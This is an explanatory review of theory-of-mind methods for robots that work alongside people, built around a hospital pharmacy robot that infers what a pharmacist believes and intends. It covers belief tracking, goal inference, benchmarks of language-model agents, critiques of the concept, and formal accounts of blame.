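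A belief record can separate these explanations by supplying a better prior. If the record shows that Mira signed before the technician replaced the label, the robot might start with a probability of 0.8 for the false belief and 0.1 for each of the other explanations. The same step towards the door then raises the probability of the false belief to 0.88 and that of a decision to skip the check to only 0.11.

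Some evidence suggests that modelling beliefs helps even when only the goal matters. In *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, Bianco and Ognibene (2022) trained neural networks to watch a simulated agent search a grid and predict which of four objects it was after. The agent could see only nearby squares. Nobody can observe another agent's beliefs, so the networks learned about beliefs from records of the system's own searches. After training on 15 maps, a network that also learned to predict beliefs picked the right object 58% of the time when the target was still out of the agent's sight, compared with 51% for one that did not. The benefit shrank with plenty of training data, and there was none with only five maps.

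### When the robot misjudges how consistent people are

The value of β decides how much the robot reads into each step. For one or two steps towards the screen, the probability that Mira means to sign comes out as follows:

| β | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.993 | More than 0.9999 |

At 0 the robot assumes that Mira moves at random, so it learns nothing. At 5 it treats a single step as near proof.

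Suppose the right β for Mira is 0.5, because she keeps stepping round trolleys and colleagues. Even when she means to sign, 38% of her steps will take her towards the door. A robot that assumes a β of 2 will be 88% sure that she is leaving after one such step, although the evidence supports only 62%. It might call a second pharmacist while Mira is on her way to the screen. If the right β is 2 and the robot assumes 0.5, it will react too slowly, because it needs four steps to become 88% sure, although one step would justify that confidence.

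In this example, a wrong β affects how confident the robot is, and so when it acts, but not which goal it favours. With an even prior, the robot favours the goal with more steps in its direction at any β above 0. The hospital could estimate β from past mornings on which the log shows whether Mira went on to sign, and use a lower value for busy hours.

No value of β can make up for an explanation missing from the robot's options. If Mira walks to the door to fetch the badge she needs for signing, the robot will count every step as evidence that she is leaving, unless its options include "fetch the badge, then sign."

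### Tracking and correcting a false belief

In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) adapted the Bayesian approach to model a person who gives a robot instructions. Their system estimates the person's beliefs and desires together and updates these estimates throughout the task. They call the model hierarchical because the robot learns the job as smaller tasks, such as collecting an item and delivering it, which keeps the calculation manageable.

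The task was to tidy away a teddy bear and a ball in a simulated room. Fog then hid the room while the two toys swapped places, so a person who wanted the ball would send the robot to the bear. The robot noticed the swap, told the person, and asked whether to take the toy it had been sent to or go to the other place.

They checked the model on two replies. When the person sent the robot to the other place, the model inferred that the person now believed the toys had moved. When the person told the robot to pick up the toy in front of it anyway, the model continued to attribute the false belief to the person until they could see the robot holding the bear. The same caution makes sense with Mira. If the robot tells her that the label is unsigned and she carries on as before, she may not have heard or believed it.

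In an online study, 110 adults each worked with one of four versions of the robot:

| What the robot took into account | What it did after the swap |
|---|---|
| The person's choice and beliefs | Reported the swap and asked what to do |
| Beliefs only | Reported the swap and picked up the toy |
| Choice only | Went where the person said and did not mention the swap |
| Neither | Went to the other place and did not mention the swap |

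People found the two robots that reported the swap more transparent than the two that did not, and better at helping them understand what had changed. Whether a robot asked what to do made no significant difference to either rating. People trusted the robot that considered only beliefs most, but the only significant difference in trust was between that robot and the one that considered neither beliefs nor intentions.

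This is good evidence that people want a robot to tell them about a change they have missed. It is weaker evidence for the belief inference itself, because the robots' lines were scripted and only two of the four mentioned the swap. A robot that announced every change without modelling anyone's beliefs would probably have done as well. Belief tracking should be more useful in a long shift, when Mira already knows about most changes.

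### Goals that change

The calculation with the screen and the door assumes that Mira wants the same thing throughout. If she turns round because a nurse has called her, her earlier steps still count as evidence that she means to sign, so the robot is slow to detect that her goal has changed.

One remedy is to allow for a change of mind between observations. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, do this with a number κ, the probability that a person's intention stays the same from one update to the next. They share the remaining probability equally among the other intentions. Applied to Mira with a κ of 0.9, the method gives these probabilities that she means to sign:

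| Mira's step | If her goal cannot change | If κ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Towards the screen | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2. Towards the screen | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 3. Towards the door | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 4. Towards the door | 0.50 | 0.11 |

After the fourth step, a robot that allows for a change is fairly sure she is leaving, while a robot that doesn't is still undecided. But one stray step also reduces the first robot's confidence much more. A lower κ makes the robot quicker to notice a real change but easier to mislead.

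Huang and colleagues used the method on an arm that helps a person assemble parts. The arm tracks which part the person is working on and whether they want to work alone or guide it by hand. It also checks for signs that it has misread them, and goes back to working on its own if it wrongly concluded that they wanted to guide it. In their user study, this system did better on trust than the alternatives and caused fewer interruptions.

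In *I've Changed My Mind* (November 2025), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues at Yale took a different approach. They gave a robot a bank of 30 recipes, each with many possible orders of steps. As a person cooks, the robot keeps track of several subsets of their past actions that might still be relevant. It assumes the person's goal is unchanged until none of these subsets fits a recipe, and then it infers a switch. To decide which earlier actions still count, it drops those that the fewest recipes share until the rest, together with the latest action, fit a recipe again.

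Similarly, suppose Mira opens the log, scans a tray, and then picks up the emergency bag. No way of checking trays includes picking up the bag, so her goal has probably changed, and the robot can stop waiting for her at the bench.

They tested every possible switch from one recipe to another, 870 in all, with simulated cooks. Some of the cooks made a mistake at one step in ten. With or without these mistakes, the robot identified the new recipe sooner than an existing Bayesian filter did, and it wasted few steps. In a single trial on a physical robot, a researcher switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the switch when the yogurt went into a glass instead of the blender, while the filter had trouble identifying the new recipe until the last step.

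The cooks took strict turns with the robot, could not pause, and never repeated an action. Mira will do things that those rules exclude, such as pausing to read a dosage or checking the same tray twice. A robot that treats pauses as ordinary would need another way to decide when one has lasted too long, and the 9:30 deadline provides it.

### Asking, or waiting for a revealing choice

A robot that is unsure of a person's goal can ask, but each question interrupts the person. In December 2025, some of the same researchers published BALI, a method that infers the goal from what the person says and does. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cook who says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and puts water on to boil. The request fits several dishes, the boiling water narrows them down,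 and the robot can ask about the sauce. A language model generates possible goals, so the designer doesn't have to list them in advance.

BALI decides when to ask by comparing uncertainty with the cost of interrupting. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain:

H = −Σ P(goal) × log P(goal)

The robot asks if

H > C × log(number of goals)

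where C is the cost of an interruption. The cost is high just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking several in a row.

With Mira's two goals, dividing H by log 2 gives 1 at the start, about 0.53 after one step towards the screen, and about 0.13 after two. If the cost C has fallen to 0.3, the robot will ask after one step but not after two. In the published rule, C depends only on the time since the last question, but a hospital would also want it to rise when Mira is dealing with an emergency.

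The robot chooses a question by estimating how much each one would reduce its uncertainty on average. Asking "Do you want something warm or chilled?" helps if the robot is deciding between oatmeal and a parfait, but not if every likely dish is warm.

The researchers ran 967 simulated trials in which the robot did not know the possible recipes. The recipes took about 23 steps on average.

| Method | Unneeded steps per trial | Correct first guess at the goal |
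|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.09 | 56% |
| Large language model alone | 11.40 | 45% |
| Actions alone | 11.75 | 50% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 58% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.10 | 75% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.12 | 79% |

Most of the saving in steps came from combining words and actions, and most of the improvement in guessing the goal came from the robot's questions. The robot asked roughly two questions per trial. When it knew the recipes and had a bank of ways to make them, it asked 1.23 questions on average and took no unneeded steps. A pharmacy is closer to this case, because the hospital has written procedures and the list of things Mira might be doing is fairly short.

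The simulated cooks never changed their minds or made mistakes. In three trials with real people, the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to compute at each step, which is slow for a busy bench.

A robot can also arrange its own work so that the person's next action reveals their goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (September 2026), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues look for "critical decision points", where people with different goals would act differently next. For example, a cook fetches the same vegetables from the shelf for a salad or a stew, but once everything is on the counter, the cook has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which shows which dish they are making.

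The robot gets people to such points by doing the steps that many recipes share, like fetching a spoon, so that the person is left with the distinctive ones. It also weighs how much each possible future would change its estimate of the goal. In the pharmacy, it could line up the trays and open the log, so that Mira has only the check left to do at the bench.

In simulations with 30 recipes, the pair averaged 0.70 steps more than the 18.7 the recipes needed. The alternatives took 7.02 to 11.0 extra steps. One alternative that looked for the same decision points but ignored what had already happened took 9.46 extra steps, so considering the task's history makes a large difference. In two trials with a physical robot and a researcher as the cook, the method took one and three extra steps, compared with seven to ten for the alternatives.

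The researchers also tested the approach on a partner with a reason to hide its goal. In a game of hide-and-seek, a researcher steered one small robot along a secret route while another robot hunted it. The hunter drove its opponent towards places where the possible routes split, then kept out of sight and watched which way the opponent went. It caught the other robot after 27 steps on average. Exploring at random took 39 steps longer, and simply chasing took 24 longer.

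These results assume that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal. A partner who has failed to do what they agreed may not be doing any of these. If Mira walks past the open log because she is distracted, the robot will wrongly conclude that she does not mean to sign. When she walks past, the robot should ask her whether she means to sign.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in what the designer has to supply.

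| Method | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate belief records | Who could see or hear each event | The main risk is that a partner has missed a change |
| Dynamic epistemic logic | The same, plus how each action changes the facts and who is watching whom | Several people share the work and may wrongly think that somebody has told the others |
| Inverse planning | Possible beliefs and goals, the value of each action, and β | The robot can watch the person but should not interrupt |
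| Inverse planning with κ | The same, plus how often goals change | Interruptions are common |
| Bank of action sequences | The usual ways of doing each job | Jobs follow known procedures and share many steps |
| Actions and questions together | Speech, and a cost for interrupting | The person can answer and the possible goals are hard to list |
| Steering towards revealing choices | A bank of action sequences, and freedom to reorder the robot's own work | Talking is difficult and the person's goal is steady |

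For tray 12, a designer could reasonably start with separate belief records and have the robot ask Mira whether she is coming back. The records deal with the replaced label, which the robot could not infer from watching her move. If the robot often has to interrupt her with that question, inverse planning with a κ below 1 is the next thing to add, taking its prior from the belief records. Dynamic epistemic logic becomes worth the effort once several pharmacists and technicians handle the same trays and each assumes that someone else has passed on the news.

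## Testing whether the robot's picture of its partner is good enough

After the technician replaces the label on tray 12, someone could ask the robot whether Mira knows that the signature is missing. The robot could correctly answer that she doesn't, but then wait at the loading point for her to come and sign, and the tray wouldn't reach the ward.

Literal theory of mind is the ability to report what someone else believes, wants or intends when asked, and functional theory of mind is the ability to act well on that knowledge. Only functional theory of mind helps a robot at work, because nobody on the ward will ask it what Mira believes. It has to notice unprompted that her false belief will delay the tray, decide to tell her, and reach her before she goes to lunch. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the difference as part of a wider "knowing-doing gap", in which a language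 model's predictions about others are a poor guide to how it will act.

Belief questions are still useful for finding faults. If the robot fails to tell Mira about the label, an engineer can ask it what she knows. A wrong answer suggests a fault in the belief record, while a right one suggests a fault in how the robot chooses its actions.

### Scoring answers and actions on the same tasks

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on both abilities at once. Its 300 tasks are set in simulated homes, where teams of agents, usually three, move objects and open or close furniture. The agents always share goals, but in half of the tasks they also have private goals, which compete with the shared ones for their time and messages.

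Every agent is barred from some rooms and can send only a few messages. In 57% of the tasks, it can message only certain partners. Each agent gets private notes with facts that others may lack, such as which cabinet a picture frame belongs in, but no instructions on whom to tell.

The goals can include knowledge as well as the positions of objects. K_a(φ) means that agent a knows the fact φ, either from seeing it or from a message. These statements can nest, so

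K_robot(K_Mira(*tray 12 has no signature*))

means that the robot knows that Mira knows about the missing signature. The tasks have up to three such layers. An agent team completes a task if all the objects and furniture end up as the goal requires. The knowledge statements become belief questions, which the agents answer at the end. For example, an agent may have to predict what a partner would report about whether a cabinet is open.

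Juneja and colleagues checked in two ways that their tasks could be solved, since a low score on an impossible task would mean little. First, they translated each goal into a planning problem in which seeing a fact and sending a message both count as steps, and each message counts against the sender's limit. If a planning program finds steps that reach the goal, a solution exists. Second, they ran each task with everyone's private notes visible to all, and rejected it if the agents still failed. When they left out this second check, 51% of the generated tasks turned out to be unsolvable even with full information. Neither check shows how well people would do with the same private notes and message limits.

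Each model attempted each task three times, with twice as many turns and messages as in the full-information run. Juneja and colleagues put most weight on success in all three runs, a sensible standard for a hospital too, because one success in three may be luck.

### What the models got right and wrong

On the hard half of the benchmark, no model completed any task in all three runs. The other figures were as follows, with single-run averages in the first four columns:

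| Model | Tasks completed, hard half | Belief questions correct, hard half | Tasks completed, standard half | Belief questions correct, standard half | Completed in all three runs, standard half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 6.7% | 63.3% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini-Flash | 4.2% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 44.2% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 | 5.0% | 52.5% | 12.5% | 34.2% | 0% |
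| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 44.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.3% | 31.7% | 10.8% | 21.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 8.3% | 36.7% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

On the hard half, the models on average got 45% of the belief questions right and completed about 5% of the tasks. The percentages and margins of error fit a sample of 40 tasks from each half, not the full 150. If that was the sample, Gemini-Pro succeeded in 8 of its 120 hard runs, each time on a different task.

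The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Juneja and colleagues kept a task only if a target model failed it with private notes and passed it with full information. This filter lowers task scores but doesn't select against correct answers to belief questions. On the standard half, five of the seven models did at least as well at the tasks as at the questions. DeepSeek-v3.2 got none of the questions right there but 37% on the hard half, which is odd for a test of one underlying ability. Answers had to follow a strict formal vocabulary, and missing runs counted as failures for three models, including DeepSeek-v3.2. Either rule could have distorted the scores.

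Juneja and colleagues also examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 of them to poor coordination over who knew what. In seven cases, an agent held back a fact until a partner had acted on a wrong guess. In one, the only agent that knew the right cabinet spent 15 turns on its own jobs. A second agent guessed, a third put the picture frame in the wrong place, and the correction came when the third had no messages left to reply with. A pharmacy robot would make the same mistake if it finished its round before telling Mira about the new label.

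In eight cases, an agent did the physical work but never made sure the partner who needed to know had heard about it. In four, agents wasted scarce messages, for instance by twice trying to contact a partner they could not reach. Other agents ignored a partner's limits. One, for example, twice asked its partner to put down a bowl in a kitchen the partner could not enter. In the tasks with private goals, some agents damaged the shared plan or revealed their own goals so early that others could block them.

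One side experiment matters more to a hospital than the scores do. When Juneja and colleagues put instructions in the private notes on whom to contact and what to pass on, the average pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. They normally exclude such instructions because an agent can follow them without thinking about what anyone knows. A hospital has no reason to exclude them, so it can require the robot to tell whoever signed a label as soon as someone replaces it, and leave the robot to work out only the cases that no rule covers.

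Developers have released newer models since the benchmark appeared in May 2026, so the figures may understate what current models can do. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark from September, still cites the 0% result. It also warns that some coordination failures come from faulty protocols or misused tools rather than a poor grasp of what a partner knows. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a different test in which one agent knows which of two boxes holds money and has to influence what another agent believes. A robot needs a simpler form of this skill to correct Mira's false belief.

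### Earlier tests, and what a hospital could borrow from them

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, examined whether language models had any theory of mind that a robot could use. They used GPT-4 as a stand-in for a person watching a robot. For example, a robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives off, which a bystander might find strange. If a language model could predict such reactions, the robot could check its plans for them before acting.

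GPT-4's answers about 20 situations were close to those of human participants. The researchers then added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 got only one of the 20 right. In a related test with a blurred video of Fetch, 15 of 20 people chose "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that accepts images recognised that it could not see the robot, but still got the main question wrong.

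Verma and colleagues' conclusion that language models lack theory of mind is too broad, because they tested only two models from 2023. One of their tests was also unfair, because they asked GPT-4 the same question ten times at the highest randomness setting and counted its changing answers against it. Their main method is still useful. A hospital could stage the label replacement twice, first with Mira watching and then with her back turned, and check that the robot speaks up only the second time. Dissing and Bolander's robot would fail because it doesn't track where people are looking.

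*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, July 2025) came closer to testing action. It used a grid game in which a simulated person wants a gem behind locked doors. The person walks towards a red door and says "Can you get the red key?", but a yellow door also blocks the way to the gem. A good helper works out which gem the person wants and brings both keys.

In 20 such scenarios, 52 students identified the person's goal 80% of the time. GPT-4o did so 85% of the time when given seven worked examples and some extra rules, but only 50% of the time with roughly the information the students had. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80% and 60% under the same two conditions, and Gemma-3-27B scored 30% and 5%. The difference between 80% and 85% is a single scenario, so at most, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 roughly matched the students when given the examples and rules. The results also suggest that worked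 examples from the pharmacy's own routine could help a robot interpret Mira's half-finished requests. But the helper could see the whole grid, and the person had no false beliefs, so the game is weak evidence of how a robot would handle the replaced label.

Staff opinions of the robot can't replace tests like these. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies, including the one by Angelopoulos and colleagues with the teddy bear and the ball. People generally rated robots that reason about beliefs as more helpful and trustworthy. But none of the studies reported how many interactions succeeded and failed, or checked whether a robot's explanations matched its actual reasoning. Before asking whether Mira likes the robot, a hospital should therefore count how often she hears about a missing signature in time over repeated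 runs.

### Whether inferring hidden states is the right aim

Some researchers think that better tests of this kind would measure the wrong thing. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, argues that theory of mind in robotics rests on three assumptions:

- **Inside-out:** hidden mental states cause behaviour and give it its meaning.
- **Mentalizing:** people understand each other by inference, not by taking part in an interaction.
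- **Sufficiency:** the behaviour and its context contain everything a passive observer needs to understand it.

Jung rejects all three as a foundation for social robots. Jung draws on studies of conversation to argue that people produce meaning together through how they respond to each other. For example, a raised hand becomes a greeting only if somebody takes it as one. A robot should therefore treat each action as a probe, watch how the person responds, and be ready to repair a misunderstanding.

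This suits Mira's ambiguous nod when the robot parks at the bench. If the robot says "Thanks, I'll collect it at 9:30" and she answers "No, I'm covering the counter", they settle the matter in seconds. The third assumption also looks weak, since watching Mira walk to the door can't show why she is leaving. The second assumption is less common in recent robotics than Jung implies. For example, Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot infers a goal and also asks about it.

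An experiment by Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (October 2026) gives the objection some support. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, four language models each controlled a simulated person and a robot through 1,000 household tasks. Letting each agent see what its partner was doing when they were in the same room reduced wasted effort for all four models, for example from 38% to 28% with DeepSeek V3.2. Making the agents predict their partner's next action before choosing their own lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 percentage points. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents treated jobs as already taken care of because they expected their partner to do them. Similarly, a robot that expects Mira to call a second pharmacist may not call one itself.

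This is a good reason to have the robot react to what Mira is visibly doing before it relies on a forecast. The agents predicted their partner's actions and never had to identify its beliefs, so this isn't evidence against tracking beliefs. Each setting also had only one run, and the simulated partner never broke an agreement.

### The argument from autism research

Elmadagli and Renoux (2026), in *Theory of Whose Mind?*, object to the concept of theory of mind. Much of the research behind it treated autistic people as lacking a theory of mind, and used that supposed lack to define what everyone else has. They call this circular and say the evidence contradicts it. Many autistic people pass false-belief tests, while many non-autistic people fail them. When autistic people improve on the tests, their parents and teachers do not rate their social adjustment any higher.

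They add that the tests depend heavily on language. Deaf children whose parents are native signers show typical development on these tests, but deaf children in hearing families without native signers show a delay. The two groups seem unlikely to differ so much in their basic capacity to understand people.

Their other main argument is the "double-empathy problem", which the autistic scholar Damian Milton described. On this view, autistic and non-autistic people both have trouble understanding each other. Elmadagli and Renoux cite research in which non-autistic people had difficulty reading autistic people's mental states from body language.

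A robot could easily inherit that difficulty. Suppose Mira is autistic and doesn't look at the robot when it speaks to her. If its designers trained it on people who make eye contact when they listen, it may conclude that she hasn't heard and interrupt her again. Worse, it might treat her looking away as a sign that she is hiding something. It would be safer for the robot to record what she could see and what somebody told her, and to ask her to confirm anything important in whatever way she prefers. The hospital should also compare the robot's error rates across the staff who work with it, because the average can be good even if the robot regularly misreads one person.

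The critique of the tests is strongest against using a single score to measure someone's social ability. It is weaker as a claim that the tests measure nothing, because Rakoczy reports that children master several differently designed false-belief tasks at about the same age. Elmadagli and Renoux agree that managing false beliefs and taking another's perspective are necessary for collaboration. They want researchers to continue that work without the name "theory of mind" or the norms that come with it. A designer who accepts their position could still build the same belief record for tray 12.

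They also question what should count as social intelligence in a robot, and whose behaviour sets the standard. *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume on theory of mind in AI edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), similarly suggests that human-like social intelligence should perhaps not be the ultimate goal. This is easy to accept for a delivery robot, which needs to know what Mira has missed but doesn't need to know how to be like her.

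### Why excuses still depend on beliefs

Jung does not discuss blame or excuses, where the case for modelling beliefs and intentions is strongest. Suppose the robot says that tray 12 has no signature and Mira replies, "I signed it." She is lying if she believes she didn't sign it, but the conversation could be the same whether or not she is lying, and her supervisor might accept her answer in both cases. The supervisor's acceptance would determine how she is treated, but it would not show what she knew when she left the bench.

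The robot should ask Mira to explain what happened, as she may be the only person who can. A defender of Jung could argue that the robot should do this instead of trying to read her mind, because people usually establish such things by asking each other for explanations. But to judge whether her account of what she knew and intended was plausible, the robot would need its record of what she had seen. A system that cannot represent ignorance could not interpret an excuse such as "I didn't know the label had changed."

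Jung credits theory of mind with major advances in robotics and says that it explains some social situations, but warns that progress will level off if robots rely on it for all of them.

For the pharmacy robot, Jung's approach works best for reaching agreements, sharing the bench and recovering from misunderstandings, because Mira is there to respond. The robot needs a record of her beliefs when she has missed a change, because she then has no reason to mention it. It needs both her beliefs and her intentions to decide whether she deserves a complaint or only a correction.

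## Finding out why the partner failed

At 9:30 the signature box on tray 12 is still empty, and the robot records a violation. The box could be empty for at least six reasons, and what the robot should say to Mira depends on the reason.

| Cause | How it could happen with tray 12 | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing of the obligation | Mira swapped shifts and nobody told her about the job | No record that she accepted it |
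| False belief that she has met it | She signed, and a technician then replaced the label | A signature on camera before the replacement |
| Inability | The signing screen rejects her badge | Failed attempts to sign |
| Changed goal | She hears the patient may go home and puts the tray aside until she knows | She starts another job without hurrying |
| Conflicting duty | A nurse calls her to an emergency | An alarm or a call just before she left |
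| Deliberate disregard | She is running late and skips a check she knows she owes | She knows the box is empty and sends the tray on |

Even in a well-run team, a person may not know about an obligation. In *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs about Plans*, Zhang and Williams mention that team members may follow different conventions and that only some of them may know about a constraint. Mira might return from leave not knowing that the hospital now requires a second signature on some trays.

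One cause can also turn into another. If a nurse calls Mira away halfway through the check, she may come back an hour later thinking she finished it. The robot should therefore keep a probability for each cause and continue updating it after the deadline.

### From cause to blame

Two people who cause the same harm may deserve very different reactions. Mao and Gratch (2003), in *The Social Credit Assignment Problem (Extended Version)*, turned an influential account of blame by the psychologist Kelly Shaver into rules that a program can apply. After a bad outcome, the program works out four things about each person involved:

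- whether the person caused the outcome
- whether they foresaw it
- whether they intended it
- whether someone coerced them.

Their example comes from an army training simulation. A trainee is leading a platoon to reinforce another unit when one of the vehicles injures a civilian. The trainee orders the sergeant to send half the squads ahead. The sergeant warns that this will leave too few soldiers for either job, but the trainee insists, and the civilian does not get help in time. The squad leaders carried out the order, but the program blames the trainee, who had heard the warning and left the others no choice.

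The same reasoning could clear Mira of blame if her supervisor ordered her to leave the bench and serve at the counter. Mao and Gratch also distinguish coercing someone to act from coercing them to bring about a particular outcome. If the supervisor said only "Clear those trays by 9:30", Mira had to clear them but could have asked a colleague to help, so skipping the checks was her own choice.

A later version of the program could blame only one person or group for each outcome, and only to a high or low degree. Tomai and Forbus (2007), in *Plenty of Blame to Go Around*, point out that people in an experiment on the program's own scenarios spread the blame more widely. Their alternative gives several people a share and ranks the shares without inventing numbers for them. From least to most responsible, it places someone who caused harm and:

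1. did not foresee it but should have
2. foresaw it but did not intend it
3. intended it under coercion
4. intended it freely.

If the technician left a note about the new label and Mira did not read it, she belongs at the lowest level. If the technician left no note, Mira may not belong on the list.

Shaver's account also separates excuses from justifications. Someone who makes an excuse denies responsibility, as in "I didn't know" or "He made me do it". Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but gives a reason not to be blamed, such as self-defence. "I thought I'd signed it" would be an excuse from Mira, and "The patient was bleeding and couldn't wait" would be a justification. Tomai and Forbus left both out of their program, so a robot that used it could not take account of her answer.

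The path model of blame, which Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe published in 2014, describes how such answers affect blame. If an observer thinks someone acted intentionally, the observer considers the person's reasons. If not, the observer considers whether the person was obliged to prevent the outcome and able to do so. This suggests that if Mira probably made a mistake, the pharmacy robot needs to know whether she could have noticed the new label. If she probably skipped the check on purpose, it needs to know why.

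### Putting numbers on blame and intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blameworthiness as a number between 0 and 1. To get it, one compares what the person did with something else they could have done:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much the person's choice raised the probability of the bad outcome. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost them, or 0 if it would have cost no more. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes a high cost less of an excuse. The person's overall score is the highest score across the available alternatives.

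The cost matters in cases like Bob's, where he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. His sacrifice would have raised Tom's chance of survival from 0 to 1, so δ is 1, but few people would blame Bob for not making it.

With invented numbers, suppose a nurse calls Mira to an emergency and she leaves without a word. The probability that the ward gets its medicine late is now 0.9, and it would have been 0.1 if she had stayed to sign. Staying would have cost 90, because it would have put another patient's life at risk, and N is 100. Her score compared with staying is

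0.8 × (100 − 90) / 100 = 0.08

If she had left for a coffee, and staying would have cost only 5, the score would be 0.76. But in the emergency she could also have told the robot as she left. Suppose that would have cut the probability of a late delivery to 0.3 at a cost of 5. Compared with this alternative, her score is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, which becomes her overall score because the highest score counts. Under the formula, then, she is excused for leaving but not for saying nothing. This fits joint intention theory, which requires partners to report a failure.

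These scores depend heavily on N, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave to whoever is judging. If N were 1,000, the score for leaving instead of staying would rise from 0.08 to 0.73. A hospital should not let a robot report such a number as if it were a measurement of Mira. The formula is more useful to a designer as a list of what the robot has to find out, including what else Mira could have done and what she would have had to give up to do it.

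The result also depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. A drunk driver may sincerely believe an accident is unlikely, as may a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings believe it is safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities they would have had after reading the warnings. To judge Mira this way, the robot needs a record of both what she saw and what she should have seen, such as the technician's note.

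Their account of intention starts from whether a person would still have acted if the action had made no difference to the outcome. If they would not have, they intended that outcome. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, and Sibella happens to be having lunch with Rufus. Louis would have planted the bomb even if it could not have hurt Sibella, so he did not intend her death, although he is to blame for it. If Mira skips the check to save time, she would probably have skipped it even if a colleague had been certain to check the tray later. She intended to save time and did not intend the patient to get an unchecked medicine.

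The simple test fails if Louis wants both of them dead. Either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb, so by that test he intended neither. The full definition avoids this by considering the two deaths together.

### Why a moral rule is not enough

A robot could have a perfect rule about unsigned trays and still do the wrong thing because someone misled it. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs (2012) shows this with a thought experiment about a robot whose only moral rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The operator wants a red tower knocked down, but it belongs to someone else.

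The robot refuses to knock down the tower, so the operator says that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. The robot believes this and knocks the tower down. Briggs then imagines a version that trusts its own sensors over what people say. The operator tells this robot that the owner has given the tower away. The robot can't check that with any sensor, and it knocks the tower down too.

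The next version stops believing anything an operator says once that operator has given an unethical order. Nobody can fool it any more, but ordinary users find it useless. One user forgot which tower was which, gave a forbidden order by accident, and could not explain the mistake to the robot because it no longer believed anything the user said.

Briggs suggests that the robot distinguish this user from the dishonest operator by checking whether the person knows the rule, knows the order would break it, and still wants the robot to carry it out. With tray 12, the robot would need to find out whether Mira knows that trays need a signature, knows that this one has none, and wants it to go anyway. If she doesn't know about the rule or the missing signature, she has made a mistake.

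Briggs acknowledges that it is difficult for the robot to judge someone's honesty when it has to rely partly on what that person says. Doctors face this problem when a patient who asks for painkillers may be in pain or may be addicted. Briggs cites Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac, who propose forming several hypotheses about such a patient, including ignorance and ill intent, and testing them against the conversation. A pharmacy robot has an advantage because it can compare Mira's account with camera footage and the log.

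### Simulating a teammate

To test hypotheses about a person, a robot needs a way to predict what the person would do if each one were true. In *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind* (2011), Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton had a robot do this by simulation. When a teammate does something unexpected, the robot runs several hypothetical models of that person to look for the most likely cause of the behaviour. The models can differ in what the person believes and in what the person does given the same beliefs, since people do not always act in the same way.

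In *ACT-R/E*, Trafton and colleagues describe a test scenario in which a robot and a person have orders to patrol the south area next. They then get new orders to go west, but when the time comes, the person heads south. The robot simulates the person with different beliefs and finds that someone who remembered only the old orders would go south. It concludes that she has forgotten the change and reminds her of it.

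The simulations run on a detailed computer model of human memory and decision-making. Trafton and colleagues argue that this improves on earlier systems, some of which assumed a robot could tell exactly what a person knows by watching them. Mira may have seen the technician replace the label and then forgotten, and a record of what she saw would not show this.

To evaluate the method, the researchers showed 35 people videos of three robots in a patrol and an office scenario. The viewers rated each robot from 1 to 7:

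| What the robot did when the person acted unexpectedly | Intelligence | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out a likely cause by simulation | 6.24 | 5.67 |
| Pointed out every difference from what it expected | 5.00 | 4.64 |
| Followed the person without comment | 2.81 | 3.28 |

All the differences were significant. Viewers liked a robot that could explain a person's behaviour, but the results don't show how often the robot would find the right explanation in real work. The method looks for slips and gaps in knowledge, so a designer would have to add models of a teammate who remembers the orders but ignores them.

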